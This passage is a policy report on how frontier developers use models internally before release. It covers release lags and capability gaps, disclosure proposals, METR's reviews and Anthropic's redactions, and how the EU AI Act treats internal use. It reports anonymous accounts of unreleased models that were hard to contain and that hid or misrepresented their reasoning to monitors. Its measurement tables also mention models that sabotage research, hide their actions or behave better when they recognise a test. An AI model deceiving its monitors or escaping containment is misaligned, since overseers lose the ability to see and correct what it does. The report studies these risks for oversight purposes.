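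Developers' motives are also mixed. Anthropic would train its models to write good code even if its own staff never used them, because customers pay for it. Coding is therefore a poor test of whether a developer's own needs determine what it builds. It would be stronger evidence if developers put a lot of effort into abilities that help AI researchers but bring in little revenue, such as diagnosing a failing training run across thousands of chips.

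## How far internal models run ahead, and the rival explanations

Two measures describe how far a developer's staff are ahead of everyone else. The release lag is the time between a model's first broad use inside its developer and its availability outside. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the developer's best internal model and its best public one on the same day. One can change without the other, because the gap depends on how much progress the company makes while outsiders wait.

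Suppose the public always gets Anthropic's new models three months after the company starts using them internally. Those models used to gain about 15.5 points a year on AECI, the company's index of benchmark scores, so a three-month lag would have left the public 3.9 points behind. If the pace of progress doubles, the same lag leaves the public 7.8 points behind, equal to six months of progress at the old pace.

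### What a point on the index means

According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. Exam boards use the same method to compare students who sat different papers. A point on the index is therefore not a percentage of correct answers. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores can't be compared with those on Epoch AI's public index because too few results link the two.

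The scale has no natural unit, so points are easiest to understand when translated into time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates that its models gained 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterward. A point used to take a little over three weeks and now takes less than two. The newer figure depends on the starting model. Starting one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives 67.4 points a year, but that estimate comes mostly from the jump to Mythos Preview, and data from later in 2026 fit 28.8 better.

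### Dated cases

| Model | Staff had it | Outsiders had it | Release lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2023 | 6 months | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, for partners | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks | About 8 points |
| A public model at least as good as Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | June 2026 | About 3½ months | About 8 points at first |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | By late September 2026 | November 9, 2026 | About 7 weeks or more | Under 2 points for an early version |
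| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Late September 2026 | Not by November 7, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | 4 to 6 points |

Mythos Preview has two rows because its lag depends on who counts as an outsider. Partners waited six weeks. The public never got that model, but in June it got Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview. So by June the public had caught up with what Anthropic's staff had been using in February, except where Fable's filters applied. Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 on the index, compared with roughly 153 for Opus 4.6, the public model it overtook. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months.

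METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. METR's November assessment of Anthropic lists the version METR tested as "Model 3 Early." 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on that assessment, lists the other unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July 2026 and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1.

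The list also includes a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released. Models could do very little AI research then, so its value to researchers probably doesn't explain why Anthropic kept it internal. A developer may leave a model unreleased because a better one is nearly ready.

### Checking the five-point estimate

METR's chart of these scores dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which makes it possible to estimate an average gap. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared the best internal and public scores day by day from late February to late September 2026 and got an average of about five points. Allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 raised the average to 5.4, and another variant gave 4.5. (Brinton wants developers to use only released models for their research, so a large gap helps his case.)

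A rough check supports him. The gap was about eight points when Mythos Preview arrived, and the public waited about 15 weeks for a comparable model. The gap seems to have been much smaller after that. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and Model 3 Early each share a date with a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. If the gap had been eight points until June and 1.7 from then until late September, the average would have been 4.8. The real gap changed more often than this, but five points is a reasonable reading of the chart.

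Five points is about two months of progress at the recent pace, or nearly four at the old one, which fits the lags in the table. This may somewhat overstate the normal gap, because Brinton's period begins with an unusually large jump in ability and an unusual decision to withhold the model. The estimate also covers only Anthropic.

The index may understate how much more staff can do than customers. Even with the same model, staff can use far more computing power on a problem. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose figure of "like 10,000x more compute." In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A lead of a few points on the index would not have led anyone to expect that result.

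### Why outsiders wait

The idea of the developer as a lead user explains why employees start using a model early. It explains much less about why customers start late, for which there are at least six other explanations. Each predicts something that the lead-user explanation does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety testing | Even a model that is useless for AI research waits, for about as long as the tests take |
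| Unfinished misuse safeguards | The release date follows the filters, and people who don't need filters get the same weights sooner |
| Staged release | Outsiders get access in order of how far the developer trusts them, however urgent their needs |
| Scarce computing power | The most expensive models wait longest, and waits shorten when new chips arrive |
| Product work | Programmers who need only basic access get a model well before people who need a finished product |
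| Fear of imitation | The developer withholds whatever would help competitors, even once it is safe and finished |

Safety testing explains at most weeks of the gap between internal use and public release. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, during which it ran a few of its own tests and studied Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Outside tests like these can run alongside the company's own, so two weeks of them would not explain a seven-week wait. Testing may take longer as models improve, since METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities without writing harder tasks. Testing also delays access for customers more than for staff, who waited only 24 hours for Mythos Preview.

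There is better evidence for another explanation, unfinished safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are close to a natural experiment, because they differ mainly in their filters. Fable 5 came back on July 1 on the condition that it use a new classifier, a program that screens requests. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes a debugging benchmark on which Fable's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The classifier had let only three of the 12 tasks reach Fable and sent the rest to a different model, and the benchmark scored those as zero. Customers had less capability than before, even though the model itself had not become worse.

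In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The lead-user account would not predict this pause. A company has some interest in presenting a delay as responsible, but this one costs Anthropic sales, and it fits what happened to Fable.

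Companies do not wait for safeguards equivalent to those for customers before using a model internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had often not deployed internal safeguards. If staff can start using a model while customers must wait for safeguards, staff will get it first even if it is no more useful to them than to customers.

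Staged release is harder to separate from this, since a developer may limit access to trusted users because its filters aren't ready. But trust also seems to matter in its own right, and employees are in effect the most trusted group. Anthropic kept offering Mythos 5 only to vetted partners even after it had built filters for Fable.

Computing power is in demand. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. But a company short of chips could still release a model at a high price or with tight limits on use, which is very different from pausing until filters improve. Product work probably adds only a little time, at least at OpenAI, which expected to give Astra to paying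 ChatGPT customers and software developers within days of giving it to the first organizations.

Fear of imitation mostly affects what a developer sells, and there is less evidence that it affects when the developer sells it. Anthropic said its redactions to the METR assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Fable has a filter on frontier AI development. In both cases Anthropic withheld the part that would help a competitor and released the rest. This could change if filters stopped working against competitors, since the company would then have to withhold the whole model.

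A clean test would compare the delay between internal use and customer release for two equally risky models, only one of which helps with AI research. No developer has published the dates needed for this comparison. On current evidence, usefulness to researchers explains why internal use begins so early and has grown so much, while safeguards explain most of the recent delay in releasing models to customers.

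### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Its more than two dozen sources, who were familiar with the companies' internal debates, described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for their monitors.

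The sources are anonymous, and the report gives no test results that an outsider could check. But neither company's reply disputes the main point. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

That reply shows a problem with using safety to explain why developers get access first. Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers, but it does much less to protect against a model that deceives its monitors. Such a model may be more dangerous with access to the company's training code than in a chatbot. Fear of misuse could therefore explain why companies have mostly used their models internally while outsiders wait, but fear of losing control would be a reason to limit internal use as well.

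### Whether research is the most valuable use

All of this assumes that a developer gains a lot by using its models for research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute a broader version of that assumption, arguing that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. If they are right, a company that kept its best models for research would be giving up the larger market.

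Erdil and Barnett start from the American economy, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research brings the total to about 0.4, or roughly a fifth of the growth. Better equipment contributed about half. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett reason that automating whatever the economy pays the most for would create the most value.

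This is a good argument about the economy, but an AI company has very different costs. Research and development was more than half of OpenAI's spending in 2025. By the same rule, OpenAI should start with its own research, although much of that money pays for chips rather than people whose work a model could do. Erdil and Barnett also point out that companies capture little of the value of their research, because others benefit from it. An AI developer that keeps its methods secret for even a year captures more of that value than most companies do.

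They also argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit automated research. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1 and one input is fixed, there is a limit to how much adding the other can raise output. At 0.7, in a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, even unlimited labor would raise output only about fivefold. Nobody knows the right figure for AI research. Cotra's estimate that methods are now improving two to three times as fast as before is below that limit, so the recent acceleration doesn't refute the argument. Even a twofold gain is worth a great deal to a company.

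Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would automate research before other jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. Many of the others involve handling samples or operating equipment. AI research involves far less of this physical work, and models have since become better than experts at choosing some machine learning experiments, so medicine has not been a good guide to AI research.

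Their case looks stronger for the rest of the economy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. One possible reason is that much of what a worker needs to know never leaves the workplace. On this view, models must be widely used before they can learn most jobs, and a developer that withholds them will fall behind in the larger market. Hong's result is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, since better training inside the company might also bring models up to the standard. Wide use also helps only if customers let the developer learn from that use.

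This gives a developer a reason to keep the lag before release short, but not to delay internal use, because employees can use a model without preventing its sale.

### Will the gap widen?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wants developers to release a model before using it to build the next one, expects the opposite. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) predicts that the gap will grow by default as models take over more AI research. One reason is that a constant lag leaves customers further behind when progress speeds up. He also expects the lag itself to lengthen, because releasing a model takes effort away from research. Developers have to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud companies, and train the model for things they don't need, such as designing slides.

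Patel adds a political reason. He thinks AI may be only a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each release then threatens another group of workers, companies may prefer to improve their models out of public view. Meanwhile, income from customers will matter less to them than being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Anthropic's pause is the best evidence for the forecast, because while it lasts, the gap will widen every time staff get a better model. The accounts from inside the companies and the rapid growth in Anthropic's share of Claude use also support the forecast. Patel also cites the leaked letter's estimate that training, experiments and internal use of Claude take more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power. That is a smaller change than it sounds, because Epoch AI's figures imply that about 60% of Anthropic's spending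 on computing already went to research and development in 2025, and both percentages include training models for customers.

The record up to November 2026 gives Patel less support. The gap on Anthropic's index was about eight points in the spring and apparently under two at times in the summer. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, September and November, and the second interval was shorter than the first. The lags in 2026 were also all shorter than GPT-4's six months, though that comparison covers two companies and only a few models. Filters and interfaces carry over from one model to the next, so the work needed to release a model need not grow as fast as Patel suggests.

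Developers also have financial reasons to keep releasing their models, which weakens Mills's argument. Frontier developers still need customers to help pay for their chips, and Anthropic is now a listed company whose shareholders will expect revenue. A competitor that keeps releasing its models could take customers from one that stops. Mills mentions a compromise in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell business or science products that use them. Outsiders would then get some of the benefit without access to the models, and the capability gap would be harder to define.

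The arithmetic is the most reliable part of the forecast. If Anthropic's pace doubled again, to nearly 58 points a year, it would have to cut the average wait before release to about one month just to keep the gap at five points, and its filters are currently slowing releases down. If progress keeps accelerating, the capability gap will probably widen even if the lag does not grow. It is much less likely that companies will stop releasing strong models altogether, at least while they depend on customers for money.

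## What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's capability gap only because the company let METR publish a chart of its internal scores. Once a model is on sale, anyone can pay to test it, compare its price with a competitor's, and read other customers' complaints without the developer's permission. An outside benchmark showed how Fable 5's new filter affected its performance, but outsiders could not run that benchmark on Anthropic's Model 4 while it stayed internal. Public access also lets outsiders compare models over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts many developers' models on one scale and finds that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

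Prices are informative because someone outside the company has agreed to pay them. If a drug company pays $1 million a year for a model, it presumably expects at least that much benefit. When an OpenAI researcher uses the same model, there is no price, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what the use was worth. Sales don't reveal everything, though. Amazon, for example, rented out servers for nine years before it published separate results for that business.

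For decades, official innovation surveys also missed what users built for themselves and never sold, because they counted a new product only when a company put it on the market. Suppliers could miss these innovations too, as the sellers of circuit-board software did until Urban and von Hippel sent out their questionnaire.

Asking users worked because there were many of them and most had little reason to hide the answer. Only a few companies build frontier models, and all of them have commercial reasons to say little. An evasive answer that would hardly matter among 136 responses could hide most of what a survey was meant to find if there were only four.

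### What companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The questions come under four headings, and the table gives one example from each.

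| Heading | Example question | Benefit of an answer | Risk of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones? | Outsiders can judge how fast the company is automating research | Competitors may speed up their own automation in response |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Outsiders can judge how far an undetected error might spread | A low figure could attract criticism or reveal how the company works |
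| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Experts may spot weaknesses the company missed | Details could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around the monitors |
| Governance | Who has access to the models, and which uses does the company prohibit? | Outsiders can assess the risk of misuse by staff | A company could point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own |

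Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities for companies unwilling to answer everything: which worrying behaviors the company monitors for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process human experts review. The last would probably be the most informative to outsiders, but a low figure would also be among the most embarrassing to publish, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it may belong in a private report to a regulator.

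One proposal calls for a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. A separate report would be better than a chapter in a system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release something. But 90 days is a long time at the current pace. Anthropic's models now gain about seven points on its index in that time, more than the average gap between its internal and public models. Early reports after a significant change would therefore matter more than the quarterly ones, and the company would decide what counts as significant.

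The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the answers. Charnock and colleagues accept this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, since their reports create a written record that someone could later use against them. That record deters them only if someone eventually sees the underlying evidence.

### Fourteen measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures to track how much of a company's research AI is doing and how large the "oversight gap" is. This gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen it by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by helping them review. The table lists the measures and one weakness of each.

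| Measure | Data needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Benchmark results, ideally with human scores for comparison | Benchmarks have clearer goals than real research |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Skilled volunteers and matching tasks | The result depends on which experts and tasks the organizers choose |
| Planted sabotage | A copy of the company's research systems, and a model instructed to cause trouble | It doesn't show whether a model would try this without instructions |
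| Misalignment tests | Results from tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | A model may recognize the test and behave better |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Results from models trained or run with different amounts of computing | Old scores can get cheaper to reach while the best score stands still |
| Staff estimates of their own speedup | Regular surveys | People may stop counting a task once AI does all of it |
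| AI's role in major decisions | A short survey whenever managers approve a big training run or a release | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Software that classifies what is on their screens | It misses thinking done away from the computer |
| Defects in AI's work | Records of who reviewed each piece of work and what faults turned up later | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI's errors |
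| Attempts to subvert research | Monitoring logs and incident reports | A model that hides its actions well produces a low count |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Personnel records | Researchers can become more valuable before AI replaces any of them |
| How the company divides its computing | Usage records, sorted by activity | Internal use may grow simply because the company bought more chips |
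| Computing's share of research spending | Spending on chips and on staff | A change in chip prices moves the share even if automation doesn't change |
| What AI may do without approval | Lists of permissions from every team | A permission doesn't show how often a model uses it |

Some of these figures are already causing confusion. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in merged code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Its staff also reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. The straightforward reading is that the model is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers very unlikely. Staff who answered "four times" may have been thinking only of the tasks they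 give to the model. According to Brinsa, the later figure of about 12 times came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together, since each can compensate for another's weaknesses. Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-written changes a week, and reviewers miss a fault in 2% of them. Later it merges 8,000 a week, and this defect rate falls to 1%. The number of faults reaching the company's systems has still risen from 20 a week to 80. Somebody who saw only the defect rate would think that oversight had improved. Seeing only the volume of code would also mislead them, because they would think that research had sped up eightfold.

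More data would not settle every argument. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, supports giving outsiders better indicators. But it warns that experts disagree partly because they hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same new figures differently. One example is the dispute over how much of Anthropic's acceleration to credit to AI and how much to chips.

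### Two versions of the August risk report

A risk report is a developer's account of the harm its models could do, the evidence for that assessment, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic published one in August 2026 and gave METR a fuller private version. Both versions included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but the two versions gave rather different impressions.

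According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. It also said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, whose figure of 1.97 came from a leading indicator in the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

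The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The public wording was defensible as a best estimate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading about the uncertainty. A reader would reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was confident it was below two, when it privately thought it might already be above. No plausible measurement of research speed can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so if the company says which side of the line it is on, it should also give a range.

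In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's assessment on November 5, nearly three months after the risk report came out. That week, Anthropic told potential investors, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interpreted METR's evidence to mean that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

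Filings like this could become a useful source because a company that sells shares can be sued for failing to disclose risks. But this one doesn't prove that Anthropic was more candid with investors than with other readers. Its models had improved since August, so its honest estimate may have changed too.

The public still learned a great deal from the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been skeptical of these documents but changed his mind after reading this one. It ran to 186 pages and included alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. He praised it on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst of it.

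Outside review can test that assumption. METR also had non-public material when it examined the previous report, from February, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. It later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Anthropic might have faced no pressure to do so without a reviewer who had seen non-public material.

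### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR got more internal data for its November assessment than it had expected. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks. That is a serious loss because METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration is among the most worrying in the assessment. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

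METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers can still check much of the statistical argument. With the published scores and dates, they can test how much the estimate of 1.9 changes if they leave out the unreleased models or choose a different starting date. They can also see that the published confidence interval is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of models. They can't check whether Anthropic's internal benchmarks measure anything useful, or examine all METR's reasons for crediting AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The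 METR team did not all agree on the overall conclusion.

Companies can share evidence with outsiders without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger of AI agents acting without authorization inside the companies. Except where noted, none of the four redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence about whether agents might escape control is embarrassing but much less useful to a competitor than evidence about what makes research faster.

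### Public, confidential or delayed

Anthropic says the redacted details could speed up other developers. Publishing them could therefore increase the risks of faster AI research, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's revenue, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have redacted them for safety alone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

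On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declining to share the full report. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but does not rule out showing it to a committee in private.

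Byrne's argument is reasonable, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a parliamentary committee has less technical expertise than METR. The committee might learn more from a confidential METR briefing than from the raw document. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the company.

The reasonable level of secrecy depends on the information. Developers should normally immediately publish any estimate of how fast their research is going, with an honest range. Anthropic's private remark that it might have exceeded a factor of two contained no technique that a competitor could copy. Publishing the remark might have encouraged competitors to automate faster, but OpenAI had already announced that it was trying to build an automated researcher.

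Figures on how a company divides its computing power are more sensitive, because they can reveal its strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this information confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals give limited protection in such a small industry. If three companies report and a regulator publishes the average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two.

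Developers have a stronger case for keeping the details of a new training method secret than for withholding anything else. A regulator or evaluator may need those details to judge whether progress will continue, but the public mostly needs to know what the regulator or evaluator concluded.

Some of this information could be disclosed after a delay. Charnock and colleagues propose telling regulators immediately how an internal model relates to the company's other models, and telling the public a little later. Valuable research secrets would need a longer delay. If such secrets usually leak within about a year, as the 1985 survey of American firms suggested, publishing them after a year might do a company little harm. That would be too late to help decide whether to allow the next model, which might already have been in use for months. But it would let outsiders check whether METR had judged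 the evidence well, and a company that expected such a check would have more reason to be careful in its first report.

Requiring more disclosure can also backfire, because a company that must publish every weakness it finds may search less thoroughly. This is one reason to keep some reviews confidential, especially tests that try to defeat a company's safeguards. But it is a poor reason to keep the overall result secret, because the public then couldn't tell a company that had looked and found little from one that had never looked.

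### Staff reports and leaks

Employees know things that never appear in risk reports. Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models in 2026 came from people who talked without permission. This includes the accounts of models that were hard to contain and the letter estimating how much of Claude's use is internal. News of OpenAI's canceled GPT-6.1 Astra came from a newspaper report rather than a company's decision to inform the public.

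Leaks are an unreliable substitute for disclosure. People who talk to reporters may have a grievance or be more worried than their colleagues, and outsiders can rarely check what they say. Leaks can also reveal technical secrets to competitors, which a confidential report to a regulator is less likely to do.

Even candid employees may not know how much AI has sped up their company's work, which is what outsiders most want to know. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI, as Brinsa notes, so a single whistleblower could not have settled the matter. Staff can report much more reliably on specific facts, such as when a model went into use, what it did to a colleague's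 files, or whether a manager ignored a warning.

A protected way to report concerns is better than a leak for that kind of information. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose their reporting channels, and note that OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns. An internal channel is of little use to outsiders if the complaint is about the managers who run it. Staff would then need to report to someone outside the company, such as a regulator who can keep their names confidential and ask the company for its records.

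## Which laws apply to a model before it is released

A regulator needs legal authority to demand a company's records, and many laws grant it only once the company sells something. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation, which is usually based on the assumption that a company finishes developing a product before anyone relies on it and that the danger comes from customers' use, so legal duties can wait until the product reaches the market. This suits a product like a toaster, which harms nobody outside the factory until it is sold, but it fits badly with a model that spends months doing its developer's research before any customer sees it.

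### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps common to all four, though some handle internal use much better than others.

One gap is that laws often exempt research, or apply only when a company "deploys" a model, without explaining how they treat internal use. A model that writes training code for its successor is doing both operational and development work, so its developer can plausibly describe the use as either.

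Another gap is that companies assess their systems at fixed points, while internal systems keep changing. Customers want a stable version, but staff can retrain an internal model on the company's own code, connect it to other models or split it into several variants whenever they like. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to report, it need not disclose anything until the next scheduled report.

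Regulators also lack information about which internal models exist, because these models don't attract the complaints and outside tests that public models do. A regulator may need to know how capable a model is to show that the law applies, but be unable to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a congressional bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying models that break the rules applies only to access for people outside the company. A developer could use a powerful model internally for years without the department finding out.

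Better drafting could close much of the first gap, and more frequent reporting would narrow the second. The lack of information is harder to fix, although it is easy to overstate for frontier AI, because there are few developers and officials already know their names. But officials don't know which models those companies are using, or what for.

### How the EU's AI Act treats a company's own use

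The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and the answer for internal use depends on the difference. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, the law applies to a company that does either of these things with a system:

- **Placing on the market** means making the system available on the EU market for the first time.
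- **Putting into service** means supplying it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union."

For general-purpose models, which include Claude and GPT-6 Astra, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market.

A company that gives its new coding agent to engineers in Dublin has fairly clearly put a system into service, but that alone brings few duties. The Act's heaviest rules for systems cover high-risk uses such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 or later, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A coding agent doesn't obviously belong in any of these categories, though an agent that evaluated the engineers' work might. The duties that matter most for frontier developers, to assess and reduce serious risks, apply to the underlying model.

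Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out how a company's own use could bring in the model as well. His most persuasive argument has three steps:

1. A model needs access to code, tools and computing power to be of much use in research. Adding these makes it part of a system.
2. The company puts that system into service when it gives it to staff in the EU.
3. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market too.

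Recital 97 makes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, general-purpose models with "systemic risk," those capable enough to cause serious harm across society, should always be subject to the rules. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the exception does not cover them. The exception should therefore be of little help to a frontier developer.

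The argument still has two weak points. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its provisions, and a developer could object that this one stretches "placing on the market" too far. The second weak point is the phrase "in the Union", because if only staff in San Francisco use the model, the company has not obviously put anything into service in Europe. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which could include research results sent to the company's Dublin office. It is less clear that the Act's duties for models would then apply.

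### When internal use counts as research

A developer might instead argue that its internal use is exempt as research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. This covers at least some of the work done before staff get access to a model. Pistillo interprets the exemption as ending once staff start using the model for real work, because the company has then put the system into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt at any stage.

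Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act could exempt a model for much longer. It covers systems and models that a company built specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else. Claude and GPT-6 Astra don't qualify, since their developers also built them to sell. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if a company builds it only to do AI research and never intends to sell it. That would depend on whether making better AI is scientific research or product development, which Recital 25 treats differently without defining either.

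Pistillo borrows a dividing line from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the behavior would be scientific research, while getting more work out of the company's chips would be product development. Kwon and Casper likewise think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption.

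This seems the most natural interpretation, but the analogy with chemicals has limits. Pistillo notes that some pure science is enormous, such as particle physics experiments at CERN, so small scale can't be a requirement. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. And one project can serve both research and product development, if researchers discover a new way for models to learn and their employer then uses it to train its next product.

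### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

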